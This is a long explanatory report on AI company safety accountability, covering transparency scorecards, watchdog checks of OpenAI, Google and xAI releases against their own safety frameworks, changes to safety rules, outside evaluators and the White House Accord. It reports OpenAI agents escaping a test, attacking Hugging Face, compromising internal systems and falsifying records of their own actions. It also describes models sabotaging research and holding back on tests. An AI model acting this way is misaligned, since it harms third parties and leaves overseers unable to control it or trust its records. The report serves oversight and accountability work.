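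*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) measured how much thirteen companies disclose about their flagship models. Its 100 indicators cover how a company builds the model, what the model can do and how people use it. IBM scored 95 out of 100, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. The average fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, but the two averages are not directly comparable because the team rewrote the indicators and changed the list of companies. Some companies did disclose less, however. In 2024, AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power and energy it used for training, but in 2025 it did not.

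| Scorecard | What it measures | Companies and indicators | Evidence from | Highest and lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Public evidence that companies kept the White House commitments | 16 companies, 30 indicators | Up to the end of 2024 | OpenAI 83%, Apple 13% |
| Future of Life Institute | Safety practices in general | 9 companies, 37 indicators | Up to 3 June 2026 | Anthropic C+, Mistral F |
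| Stelling and colleagues | What the text of a safety framework commits a company to | 12 companies, 65 indicators | 2025 | Anthropic 34%, Cohere 8% |
| Wan and colleagues | How much a company discloses about its flagship model | 13 companies, 100 indicators | 2025 | IBM 95, xAI and Midjourney 14 |

A company can do well on one scorecard and badly on another because scorecards can measure different things. OpenAI came first on the White House commitments, but it ranked fifth on the transparency index among the six companies scored in every edition. The index covers training data, energy use and many other topics that the White House commitments did not. IBM is exceptionally open about its models, but it has no full safety framework.

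Some of the scorecards share indicators, evidence or researchers, so their agreement is not fully independent. The Future of Life Institute took its indicators for safety frameworks from SaferAI and drew on SaferAI's evidence. Kevin Klyman and Rishi Bommasani worked on both the White House study and the transparency index.

### How far to trust the scores

The most obvious objection is that scorers treat silence as failure. Wang and colleagues accept this, and note that only one of the eight commitments required public reporting. But they argue that it is fair to judge the companies on what they disclose, because the companies made their promises in public and say they support transparency. They also point out that at least one company met each indicator on weight security, which suggests that the others could disclose more without helping anyone steal their models' weights.

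This is a good reply to companies that publish nothing, but the scores still don't measure security. A company can earn a point with a sentence about restricting access, and nobody outside can tell whether the restriction works. The Future of Life Institute instead did not grade the protection of model weights, because companies rarely disclose enough about it. That avoids penalizing companies that have good security but don't disclose it, though it also removes a reason to disclose anything.

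Scorers can also give too much credit for a published document. Stelling and colleagues note that xAI promised in its framework to share evaluation results, then released its Grok 4 model without a model card. Their method gives credit for the promise and deducts nothing for breaking it. It also cannot detect a bad threshold, so a company can score well for setting one far too high to catch a dangerous model. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge both problems and say outsiders cannot solve them without independent audits.

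The AI Safety Index grades companies on their conduct as well as their documents, but its graders still have to assume that companies' official reports are true. They ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment on the evidence available in early June 2026. Weeks later, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, which graders could hardly have foreseen from public documents. OpenAI had disclosed, however, that outsiders finished testing a model only after it had been widely used inside the company, and the graders had warned of a related weakness, that the risks of this internal use were going largely unexamined.

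A company's rank can depend on how the scorers weight the indicators. Wang and colleagues counted all 30 equally, so public reporting (seven indicators) mattered more than three times as much as rewards for outsiders who find flaws (two indicators). On that basis, Google scored 77% and Microsoft 73%. If the eight commitments count equally, Microsoft scores 74% and Google 72%. Neither method is wrong, and readers can try others because the researchers published every score. Readers can't do this with the AI Safety Index, because the institute keeps each grader's marks confidential.

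Scorers also have their own views and interests. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* noted that the Future of Life Institute has long advocated aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk and that several of its graders share its concerns. These views probably affect how low the grades are more than how the companies rank, since the graders hold every company to the same standard. But some indicators reward agreement on policy. One records whether a company has endorsed a 2025 statement calling for a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe, though a company can oppose the ban without breaking a promise or hiding anything.

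SaferAI has a different conflict of interest because it helped write the framework of G42, an AI company from the United Arab Emirates, and then ranked that framework third of twelve. Stelling and colleagues disclose this and publish the quotations and reasoning behind each score so that readers can check the scoring. Wan and colleagues disclose that Klyman took a job in October 2025 at Google, one of the companies they scored. They had finalized the scores before then, and Bommasani reviewed Klyman's work independently.

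Mistral, which came last in the AI Safety Index, told Axios that the index penalises companies that release their model weights. Its customers can fine-tune the models and add the safety controls they need, and Mistral argued that independent scrutiny of open models is a check on a few companies deciding in secret what is safe. The objection has some force, because one indicator scores companies on whether they stop users from removing safeguards by fine-tuning, which is very hard once anyone can download the model. But Mistral could have published the safety framework it promised in Seoul while still releasing its weights. It also has not been especially open in other ways, since it was among the three lowest scorers on the transparency index.

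Companies can improve their scores by taking part. Wan and colleagues found that companies that prepared their own transparency reports scored considerably higher, so the index partly measures how much effort a company puts into answering. Those answers can still be useful to the public, since companies disclosed new information on an average of 16.6 indicators each for the 2024 edition. Max Tegmark, who chairs the Future of Life Institute, told Axios that the institute's survey was also affecting discussions inside companies, but he offered less evidence for that effect than the transparency researchers did for new disclosures.

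### Writing promises that outsiders can check

Scorers would disagree less if companies made promises that were easier to check. Wang and colleagues recommend that a pledge state a specific goal and the evidence that would show a company had met it. They also want pledges to fit the companies that sign them. A promise to protect model weights means little from a company that mostly uses other companies' models. The White House tailored pledges this way in 2024 when it obtained commitments against AI-generated sexual abuse images, with different duties for Meta and Microsoft because they run different platforms.

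Finally, the researchers recommend that companies publish evidence of what they have done. For example, six months after signing, a company could report how it had acted on each commitment and what it had changed as a result. Anthropic already has a web page that lists its voluntary commitments and matches them to its actions, and the researchers think other developers could copy it.

Someone would still have to check these reports, because companies tend to assess themselves generously. Meta said it had met the commitment to share information about risks by publishing material on its models, but the researchers counted only information that went beyond public disclosure. Salesforce claimed credit for rewarding outsiders who find flaws, but did not specify that the rewards covered its AI systems.

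Under these recommendations, a hypothetical revision of the commitment on access to model weights would apply only to companies that train their own models. Each company would review every three months which staff can access the weights, and publish an outside auditor's confirmation that the review took place. A scorer would then know which document to look for and when, and the company would not have to reveal how its security works.

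## Checking a model release against the developer's own rules

Scorecards cover many promises at once, but a watchdog group can also check whether a developer followed a particular clause of its safety framework for a single new model. The Midas Project, which accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53, does this for the major AI companies and posts its findings on a public dashboard called Watchtower.

A watchdog can check a release against the developer's own rules without technical access, though the work takes patience. It keeps dated copies of every safety framework, because a company can replace the file on its website at any time. When a model comes out, the watchdog finds the version then in force and looks for a clause that the release triggers. The trigger might be a threshold that the company admits the model has reached, or an update big enough to require new tests. The watchdog lists what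 the clause requires and looks for each item in the system card. If something is missing, it asks the company, which may have done the work without publishing it or may read the clause differently. The watchdog then publishes the clause, the evidence and the company's answer.

The strongest findings of this kind rely only on the company's own words, when it sets a requirement in one document and admits in another that it didn't meet it. If the system card just doesn't mention a safeguard, the watchdog has shown only that the company didn't report it, which is a weaker charge.

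### GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model that writes software and can work through long tasks, on 5 February 2026. OpenAI said in the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) that this was the first model it was treating as "High" in cybersecurity. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model reaches that level if it removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale hacking, for example by carrying out attacks from start to finish on reasonably well-defended targets.

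OpenAI based the classification on three tests. On professional-level hacking puzzles, GPT-5.3-Codex did about as well as its predecessor, GPT-5.2-Codex. On a set of real flaws in web applications, it succeeded 90% of the time, against 87% for its predecessor. The clearest improvement came on simulated networks. OpenAI gave each model 16 attempts at each of 15 attacks and counted an attack as passed if any attempt succeeded. GPT-5.3-Codex passed 12, up from 8 for its predecessor. The simulated networks had weaker defences than real ones, so OpenAI concluded only that it could no longer rule out that the model had reached High.

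OpenAI classed a model as High out of caution and wrote that the classification was "activating the associated safeguards". It could have argued that a precautionary classification did not trigger the High safeguards.

For a model rated High for cybersecurity capability, the framework requires strict security controls, protection against misuse before external release, and work to improve cyberdefence. It also requires safeguards against misalignment "for large-scale internal deployment". A misaligned model works against its developer's intentions, for example by hiding what it can do or sabotaging research. If such a model were also skilled at hacking, it might break the systems OpenAI uses to monitor it.

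In the system card, OpenAI wrote at length about its safeguards against misuse, including a monitor that reads prompts and responses, penalties for abusive accounts, identity checks, and more than 3,500 hours of attempts by testers to get past the monitor. On misalignment, it mostly described work in progress. OpenAI had been monitoring its staff's use of Codex models for five months, but it reviewed the models' actions only afterwards. It conceded that this monitoring did not prevent harm "in the way that would be adequate for a Safeguards Report", the document in which the company must show that its safeguards are good enough.

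OpenAI's documents therefore seemed to contain both a requirement and an admission that the company had not met it. OpenAI defended itself in a note a few lines further down, writing that it had "recently realized" that the framework's wording was ambiguous. It said it had meant to require misalignment safeguards only when High cybersecurity capability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long plan without human direction. It promised to clarify this in future versions.

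The Midas Project made its allegation within days. OpenAI replied that the model had not shown long-range autonomy, according to proxy tests and the judgement of its internal experts (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*). Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the AI safety advocacy group Encode, read the same documents and wrote that "it doesn't look ambiguous to me". Gallagher reports that the writer Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, also found the wording clear.

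### Which reading fits the text

The phrase OpenAI relies on appears in the framework's column explaining why High cybersecurity capability is dangerous. OpenAI wrote there that a model able to bypass its controls could, "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, undermine its defences against every other risk. The next column lists the required safeguards and does not make them conditional on long-range autonomy.

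Another part of the framework makes OpenAI's reading harder to accept. A separate table covers long-range autonomy. If a model has that ability and also reaches High in any category, the listed response is to require a report on misalignment safeguards. That already covers an autonomous model with High cybersecurity skills, so the cybersecurity clause would add very little if long-range autonomy were an unstated condition of it. OpenAI could reply that the table lists only "potential" responses, and that the cybersecurity clause made one of them a firm rule.

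An appendix to the framework also counts against OpenAI. It lists five claims that the company might use to show that its misalignment safeguards are sufficient. One is that the model cannot act autonomously, which OpenAI would support with tests of long-range autonomy. The framework therefore already included the argument OpenAI made in February, but as something the company had to prove once the clause applied. Under the critics' reading, OpenAI had to produce a report showing that the model lacked autonomy, whereas OpenAI's reading required no report until there was evidence that the model had it.

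*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a post on the forum LessWrong about the 2025 text, interpreted the clause long before anyone had a stake in its meaning. It listed misalignment safeguards among the requirements for a High cybersecurity model, but added the word "probably". That mildly supports the critics, but also suggests that a careful reader could have doubts. The post also called the standard for High safeguards "super vague", since OpenAI undertook only to "sufficiently minimize" the risk.

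### The evidence on autonomy

OpenAI would have struggled to prove that the model lacked autonomy, because it had no robust test for it. OpenAI wrote that it had to rely on proxies such as TerminalBench, a benchmark of tasks that a model completes by typing commands into a computer. The framework's definition of long-range autonomy requires that a model be able to carry out something like a serious cyberattack from start to finish without human direction, deceiving people where necessary. Neither a high nor a middling score on command-line tasks shows whether a model can do this.

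The outside tests in the system card had mixed results. The model solved none of the multi-stage attack scenarios set by Irregular, a security company. But testers at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation found that it was still making progress on difficult hacking tasks after tens of hours. OpenAI wrote that the results on simulated networks suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy". The Midas Project said that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already topped public rankings for completing tasks autonomously.

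Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that GPT-5.3-Codex rarely acted deceptively but was better at sabotaging AI research, when told to, than any model it had tested before. Apollo cautioned that such results may reduce confidence in safety arguments that rest mainly on what a model cannot do, which is the type of argument OpenAI made in its defence.

The critics have the better reading. OpenAI may be sincere about what it meant, but a member of the public reading the framework in 2025 could not have known that a phrase in the explanation also limited the requirement. OpenAI could easily have amended the framework before it needed the exception. Instead, it published its interpretation in the system card of the first model to trigger the clause. This shows that OpenAI failed to follow a published rule, but it is much weaker evidence that the model was dangerous. OpenAI's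 monitoring suggested that the model had little tendency toward misalignment, and Apollo's results were broadly consistent with that.

### What the attorney general has done

In February a representative of California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, told Nolan that the office was committed to enforcing the state's AI laws, but declined to confirm or deny any investigation. When Bonta subpoenaed OpenAI in September over the attack on Hugging Face, his office said it was also monitoring the wider industry's compliance with California law (California Attorney General's Office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026)). The office has not announced an action under SB 53 over the February release.

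Bonta's November lawsuit concerns the July attack, and its title page does not cite SB 53, but it still relies on the Preparedness Framework. According to Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026), an AI-assisted summary of the complaint, Bonta alleges that OpenAI failed to implement the continuous, robust monitoring the framework calls for. A ruling on that allegation would not decide the dispute about GPT-5.3-Codex, but it might show how literally a court reads a safety framework and how far a company can rely on a meaning it did not write down.

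### From High to Critical

The July attack also made OpenAI's autonomy defence much harder to repeat, because the agents reportedly worked for days without human direction. "In February, we warned that OpenAI may have skipped on its required safeguards," the Midas Project's founder, Tyler Johnston, told Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has …*. He asked where the safeguards were now that a model clearly had long-range autonomy. His point applies to the models in the attack, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model, but it doesn't show that the earlier GPT-5.3-Codex had the same ability.

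Several experts also argued that the models had reached "Critical", the framework's highest level. A model is Critical in cybersecurity if it can, without human help, find and exploit unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in many well-defended critical systems. It also qualifies if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target given only a broad goal. OpenAI had promised to halt development of such a model until it had specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard.

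Johnston thought that, on a plain reading, the models met the definition of Critical. He acknowledged a possible objection, that the flaws the agents exploited might not have included the most severe kind, such as one that gives an attacker control of a computer's operating system. That objection affects only the first way to meet the definition. OpenAI did not tell Nolan whether the models met it, and promised a technical report after its review.

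Forlini reports that OpenAI classed its next major model, GPT-6 Astra, released in early September, as Critical in cybersecurity. Anyone checking that release would need to know what OpenAI's Critical standard was and when OpenAI adopted it. The 2025 framework had no Critical standard, and OpenAI wrote there that it expected to update the document before any model reached that level. According to Headwaters Wire's summary of the state's complaint, OpenAI announced a pause in training its most capable models on 25 September and ended it on 1 October. Six days could be enough to satisfy the clause if OpenAI already had the safeguards and only needed to write down the standard, but the pause could also have had nothing to do with the clause. An outsider would need a dated standard to tell which explanation is right.

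The Midas Project's September complaint required less interpretation. In its Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI had committed to placing each new model in one of three risk tiers for each of four dangers: cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Forlini found no tiers in the system cards of GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI replied that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach and that the newer document explains how its practices fit legal requirements. But the Preparedness Framework has no separate assessment of loss of control, so it can't substitute for the missing tier for that danger. OpenAI may have assigned the tiers privately, but it would still have to explain why they were missing from the summary of risk assessments that SB 53 requires with a new model.

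### Google and the duty to test again

Google's Frontier Safety Framework commits the company to new evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". On 12 February 2026, Google released an update to Deep Think, a mode of its Gemini 3 model that spends longer on hard problems. According to Gallagher, the updated mode scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of reasoning with abstract puzzles, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro.

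The Midas Project asked Google whether it had published new risk evaluations. A spokesperson answered that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so that model's evaluations applied. When the group asked again, Google added that it had run further safety evaluations and that these had cleared the model for launch. Google brought out Gemini 3.1 Pro a week later and published a separate model card for it. Gallagher infers that Deep Think had been running on this newer model, and that for seven days Google had answered questions about it by citing evaluations of Gemini 3 Pro.

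That inference is plausible, but Google did not confirm it. Comparing the scores is also complicated, because a mode that uses more computing power on each answer should beat the ordinary model. Still, a jump of that size looks like a "material increase in performance" whichever model the mode used. Google's second answer suggests that it may have met its duty to test, but it published nothing that would let anyone check the tests.

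In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter, organised by the campaign group PauseAI, that accused Google DeepMind of breaking the Seoul pledge. Google had opened Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public on 25 March 2025 but published the first model card about three weeks later, and that card left out details that critics considered essential. The signatories also objected that Google had been slow to explain outside testers' role. Google had described the March version as experimental and maintained that it was honouring its commitments.

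The Seoul pledge sets no deadline for reports, so the letter did not establish a clear breach. But calling the model experimental was a weak excuse, because a model available to the public can cause the same harm whether or not it has that label. SB 53 now requires the developers it covers to publish a transparency report no later than the day they deploy a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an old one, according to the law firm Mintz (2025). The phrase "substantially modified" will probably cause arguments like the one over Deep Think.

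### xAI and a threshold with a number

Anyone could check with simple arithmetic whether a model stays within xAI's 50% limit on dishonesty in the MASK test. The limit comes from the framework xAI published in August 2025, six months after the Seoul deadline. MASK compares a model's answers under pressure to lie with its answers to neutral questions on the same facts.

One week later, according to Gallagher, xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, which had scored 71.9%. xAI justified the release by saying the threshold did not apply to a model designed for coding. The Midas Project counts this as ignoring the rule. If the framework covered all of xAI's models, this is the clearest breach among these cases. A coding model may have fewer chances to mislead people in conversation, but it also acts on a user's computer, often with little supervision, so dishonesty about what it has done could matter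 more there than in a chat.

Because the test gave a number, the two sides did not dispute how dishonest the model was on it, only which models the rule covered. xAI could have avoided that dispute with one sentence in the framework if it had considered coding models before releasing one. Its later model Grok 4.1 Thinking scored 49%. That is close enough to the limit to raise the questions of how much the score varies between runs and whether xAI trained the model with this test in mind, since a model can pass a published benchmark without becoming more honest in general.

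### When the company changes the rule

A watchdog that compares a release with the framework in force will find no violation if the company has already removed the clause the release would have broken. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is the most important example, because many people regarded it as the strongest commitment any developer had made. In version 3.0, published in February 2026, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause when it could not put the required safeguards in place. It promised more disclosure instead, including regular reports on its models' risks and a public list of safety goals.

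Anthropic's leaders gave two reasons. Holden Karnofsky described pressure to declare that models had not reached the thresholds, because a finding that they had could have forced a ruinous slowdown while competitors kept building. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief scientist, told TIME that it made no sense to keep unilateral commitments when competitors were "blazing ahead".

Karnofsky gives a good reason to change the promise, but not obviously a good reason to drop the pause. Any threshold with expensive consequences gives a company a motive to misjudge its own test results. Anthropic could have reduced this problem by letting outsiders decide whether a model had crossed the line. Kaplan's reason bears more directly on the pause. If one careful company stops and the others continue, the world may get the same dangerous models slightly later, from less careful developers. But Anthropic already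 had competitors when it made the promise, and the public could reasonably have assumed it had taken them into account.

Two critics cited by Gallagher, Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht, had predicted this in July 2024, when they wrote that such policies "can and will easily be discarded once they become inconvenient". They argued that the investors and computing companies that pay for training runs would not accept safety commitments that reduced their returns. On this view, the sincerity of a company's leaders matters little, because a company that refuses to compete loses the money it needs to stay at the frontier. The change at Anthropic fits this prediction, but it also fits Kaplan's account that its leaders came to think pausing alone would do no good.

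Anthropic had also separated its Responsible Scaling Policy from its legal duties. It had endorsed SB 53, saying the bill would make all developers explain how they assess and reduce risks. But shortly before the Act took effect, Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to comply with it. Gallagher describes that document as much thinner than the Responsible Scaling Policy, with risk tiers but no binding safeguards for them. Because Anthropic kept its detailed promises in the voluntary policy, the Act's rule that a developer must justify changes to its framework probably did not apply when Anthropic dropped its pause commitment.

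A reasonable argument for keeping two documents is that a voluntary policy lets a company aim higher without risking a fine. That argument would be stronger if Anthropic had kept the ambitious promise. Having two documents also makes audits less useful. Gallagher expects an auditor would probably find that Anthropic complies with the Frontier Compliance Framework, because the company designed it to be easy to follow.

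In February 2025, Google dropped a simpler kind of promise, a list of applications that its AI Principles said it would not pursue. The list included weapons and surveillance that violates international norms. Google had published the principles in 2018, after employees protested against its work on a Pentagon drone project. It replaced the list with a general commitment to use human oversight and to respect widely accepted principles of international law and human rights. Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior Google executive, wrote that democracies should lead in AI development at a time of global competition.

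Google removed its weapons pledge because it had changed its mind about whom it was willing to work for, not because it had found a mistake in how it measured something. Companies may do this, and Google gave a reason, but people had relied on the pledge. An engineer who joined in 2019 because of it had no say in its removal and could only object or leave.

### Telling a correction from an escape

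Frameworks need revision because developers wrote them before the dangerous models existed, and some of the thresholds were bound to be badly chosen. Critics who treat every deletion as a betrayal give companies a reason to promise nothing specific or to keep useless tests for appearances.

The timing of a rule change can be misleading evidence of bad faith. Companies often weaken a rule just as a model is about to trigger it, as OpenAI did with its note on GPT-5.3-Codex. But that is also when they are most likely to notice a real flaw, because nobody has had to apply the rule before.

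The company's handling of the current release is more informative. If it thinks a clause is badly written, it can still follow the clause this time and change it for the next model. OpenAI could have written the misalignment report, argued in it that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked autonomy, and admitted that its tests were poor. That would have taken some staff time and perhaps delayed the release. A company that refuses to comply even when it would take little effort gives readers more reason to suspect that it wanted to avoid the result.

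The reason for changing a rule matters too, as does what replaces it. If a company says a test no longer measures what it thought, it can support that claim with data, and other researchers can examine it. The claim that competitors are moving faster may be true, but it would justify dropping almost any safeguard that costs money. A company that corrects a faulty threshold normally still needs some threshold, so a revision that replaces one with a general intention needs a better explanation than one that moves it.

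By these standards, Anthropic's version 3.0 is a mixed case. The company announced the change, defended it in public and added disclosure duties, but it removed its most demanding commitment more because of competition than because of any error in the policy. OpenAI's note looks more like an escape, whatever the company intended, because the new interpretation excused the release that had exposed the problem. xAI's exemption for coding models is even worse, since it appeared only after a model had failed the test by more than 20 points.

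Existing publication rules give readers only part of what they need to check a release against the developer's own rules. The Seoul pledge sets no deadline for explaining a change, and SB 53 allows 30 days, so a developer can apply a weaker rule before explaining it. OpenAI published a list of twelve key changes with its 2025 framework, including its decision to stop tracking persuasion as a category and the reason for it. Such a summary helps, but the company decides which changes to call clarifications.

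Several further rules would make evasion easier to see:

- The company keeps every past version of its framework online, with the dates it was in force and the exact words that changed.
- Each system card names the version that applied and lists every clause the model triggered, with the evidence that the company met it.
- A weaker rule takes effect only after a notice period, and never for a model that the company has already begun to test against the old one.
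- If the company decides to break a clause, it says so before release and gives its reasons.
- The company publishes any interpretation that narrows a clause as an amendment to the framework, so that a note in a system card cannot change the rule.

The notice period would cause the most trouble. A company might find that a test was giving dangerous information to the model's users, or that a required safeguard had a security flaw, and need to change its practice within a day. Under the fourth rule, it could do so by openly breaking the clause. The public would then see an admitted exception and the reason for it, which a watchdog can check far more easily than a clause whose meaning has quietly changed.

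## Outside evaluators, auditors and independent researchers

A watchdog reading a system card may notice that a safeguard is missing, but it can't tell from the card whether a safeguard the developer describes ever worked. To find out, an outsider has to examine the model or the company's records, or question the people who run it.

### Testing, auditing and investigating

Outsiders do three jobs at AI companies, though people often call all of them evaluation. One example is the invented clause that requires monitoring before the release of a model that can break into a well-defended network. An evaluator tests whether the model can break in. An auditor finds out when engineers switched on the monitoring and who approved the release, to check whether the company followed the clause. If the model later attacks a real network, an investigator works out what it did and why.

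| | Testing a model | Auditing compliance | Investigating an incident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access needed | The model, preferably with its raw reasoning and without its refusals | Dated test results, server logs, approval records and interviews with staff | Full logs of the incident, the models involved and the staff who responded |
| Who pays | The company usually supplies computing power, and some evaluators also charge a fee | Normally the company | The company or the investigator's donors |
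| Who can hold back findings | The company can usually remove confidential facts | The company, unless a law requires publication | The company, unless a public authority investigates |
| What a report can establish | That the model can do at least what it did in the test | Whether the company kept its own rules | What happened in one case, and perhaps why |

A successful test is more informative than a failed one, because a failure may only mean that the evaluators had poor tools or that the model recognised the test and held back.

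Outside evaluators have also tended to test the final version of a model, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that some of the worst risks arise earlier, while the company is using the model internally. Many risks also depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use of the model. Apollo was trying to become an embedded evaluator, one that works inside a developer, so it had an interest in this conclusion. But the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face supports it, because OpenAI never intended to release the main model involved.

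METR has tried to get around the problem by assessing companies instead of releases. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, each participating company gave METR its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought (the text in which a model reasons before it acts). The companies also supplied non-public information about how they used and monitored AI internally. METR wrote a private report for each company, let the companies decide which non-public facts it could disclose, and then wrote the public report.

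METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* says that METR doesn't accept payment for its risk assessments, though companies give it access and let it use their models for free. Few organisations can afford to work this way. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that nobody has settled how to fund independent evaluation. Anthropic and the consulting firm Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build capacity for it. Accenture also makes money by helping businesses adopt AI, including Anthropic's models, so it has more to lose than METR from a damaging finding.

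### METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped a cybersecurity test and attacked Hugging Face. On 29 July, OpenAI agreed to let two METR researchers and a colleague from Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, investigate the agents' behaviour. The three published their findings four weeks later in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

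The investigators planned to spend two days at OpenAI but stayed six, because OpenAI twice invited them back after they raised questions about the data. By the end they had about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents' work, up from about 285, and more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had exchanged. They also spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers.

METR took no fee, but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models for its analysis. OpenAI could redact any non-public information, but METR kept the right to describe the terms and general scope of the work. The two sides also agreed on seven questions: which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, whether they worked together, and whether the test itself contributed. OpenAI asked for the last question, and the other six resembled ones METR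 had proposed before.

METR found that many agents had joined the attack despite recognising that it went beyond their assigned task, and that some had looked for ways to falsify the records of their actions. It gave no verdict on OpenAI's conduct. The agreement excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach, the quality of the company's own inquiry and planned fixes, whether the attack was part of a wider pattern, and how training had produced the behaviour.

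The findings therefore can't show whether OpenAI broke its safety framework, and OpenAI can't cite them as evidence that it complied. California's attorney general, who alleges that OpenAI failed to keep its tests under constant oversight, would need evidence about what staff were watching and when, which METR did not set out to collect.

The investigation was also limited in several ways. It covered events only up to 13 July, though agents compromised more of OpenAI's own systems after that date. The investigators could not run the main model involved, which OpenAI said it had deactivated and closed to its own researchers too. They could request data from OpenAI's systems but could not search those systems themselves. The agents had also tampered with the evidence. METR found small falsified passages in about 7% of the transcripts and could not rule out having missed subtler ones.

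The investigators had six days to review more than a thousand very long transcripts, too many to read themselves, so they gave much of the reading to AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. These agents made mistakes that went unnoticed for some time, and they tended to adopt the point of view of the agent whose transcript they were reading. METR did not catch them lying, but was not confident that it would have noticed if they had.

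METR reported that OpenAI's redactions removed nothing important to METR's conclusions beyond what the text notes. But METR depends on good relations with companies and did not want to discourage them from inviting investigators in future. It wrote that these concerns had affected some of its drafting and redaction decisions, though it stood by its substantive findings. This disclosure makes the report more credible, but any investigator who needs a company's invitation will face the same pressure.

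OpenAI published its own account on the same day (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). METR had not seen OpenAI's account beforehand and did not check its claims.

A month earlier, METR had called for a more regular system. It wants companies to log every incident in which agents clearly violate their developers' or users' intentions, and to have the most serious ones investigated in depth, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Oversight goes further in aviation, where the US National Transportation Safety Board can subpoena records and publish its findings on plane crashes without the airline's permission.

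### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the Accord. The chief executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta and Nvidia signed for their companies, Elon Musk signed for xAI, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, signed for OpenAI. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* quotes much of the text, which has the title "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Each company training and deploying frontier models is to set up four layers of control:

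1. internal controls that monitor models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, covering cyber, biological and chemical risks, and that keep models from hacking other systems;
2. an internal team that checks whether those controls work and makes sure that someone fixes any problems;
3. an independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses whether the controls are "operating as intended";
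4. an independent committee of the board that oversees the work and receives reports from the internal teams and the outsiders.

The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to develop safety standards. According to Mascellino, they accepted that it might eventually make sense to turn the measures into law.

The Accord sets no deadline or penalty. The third layer also leaves the most important choices to the company, which picks the auditor and decides what "intended" means. If a company designs its monitoring to skip internal tests, the controls are operating as intended when they skip those tests. An auditor would have to question the design to catch a failure like the one in July, when OpenAI's monitoring of its models' reasoning did not run on the tests.

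The White House sees the document's voluntary form as a strength. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) quotes Trump comparing it to "a constitution" and praising the companies' "tremendous self-policing". He presented the document as proof that an industry divided over safety can still govern itself. His adviser David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility". Self-policing has practical advantages, since a company can change its controls within days and knows its own systems better than a regulator would.

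Amodei, who signed the Accord, called it only "a start". The main argument against relying on it is the companies' own history. Like the Accord, the 2023 White House pledge had no enforcement mechanism, and researchers later found public evidence for only about half of what the signatories had promised. Four of the Accord's six signatories had also weakened earlier promises to pause development. A moral obligation doesn't stop a company from weakening its promises again when a competitor gets ahead.

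### What Anthropic and OpenAI did about outside access

Anthropic and OpenAI have both connected new outside assessments to the Accord. Each had promised something similar before signing it, however, so it is hard to know how much difference the Accord made. (xAI has given METR access to models for evaluations, but testing a model is not the same as auditing a company's controls.)

Anthropic promised in September to embed evaluators with access comparable to an employee's. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) announced that a METR team had begun to receive this access. Anthropic was also working with Accenture and SecureBio and was in early talks with several others, including Hugging Face. It said evaluators should hold no shares in the company they assess.

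The first results showed that evaluators can have access to evidence without being free to publish it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how far AI was speeding up the company's own research. METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove information that "could accelerate other AI developers". That is a sensible reason for secrecy, but readers cannot check whether it applied to each redaction. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers can at least see how much they must take on trust.

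On 12 September, after Anthropic made its promise, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" to OpenAI's internal systems. Ten days later the company published principles for assessors. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that these include time to fix findings before publication. Security researchers often give software makers such a period, commonly 90 days, so that attackers can't exploit an unrepaired flaw. The delay makes less sense when the finding is that a company broke a promise, because publishing it doesn't help attackers.

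On 16 November, in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, the company named four organisations:

- Apollo Research is sending six people for four months to study whether models covertly work against their developers and whether anyone would detect it.
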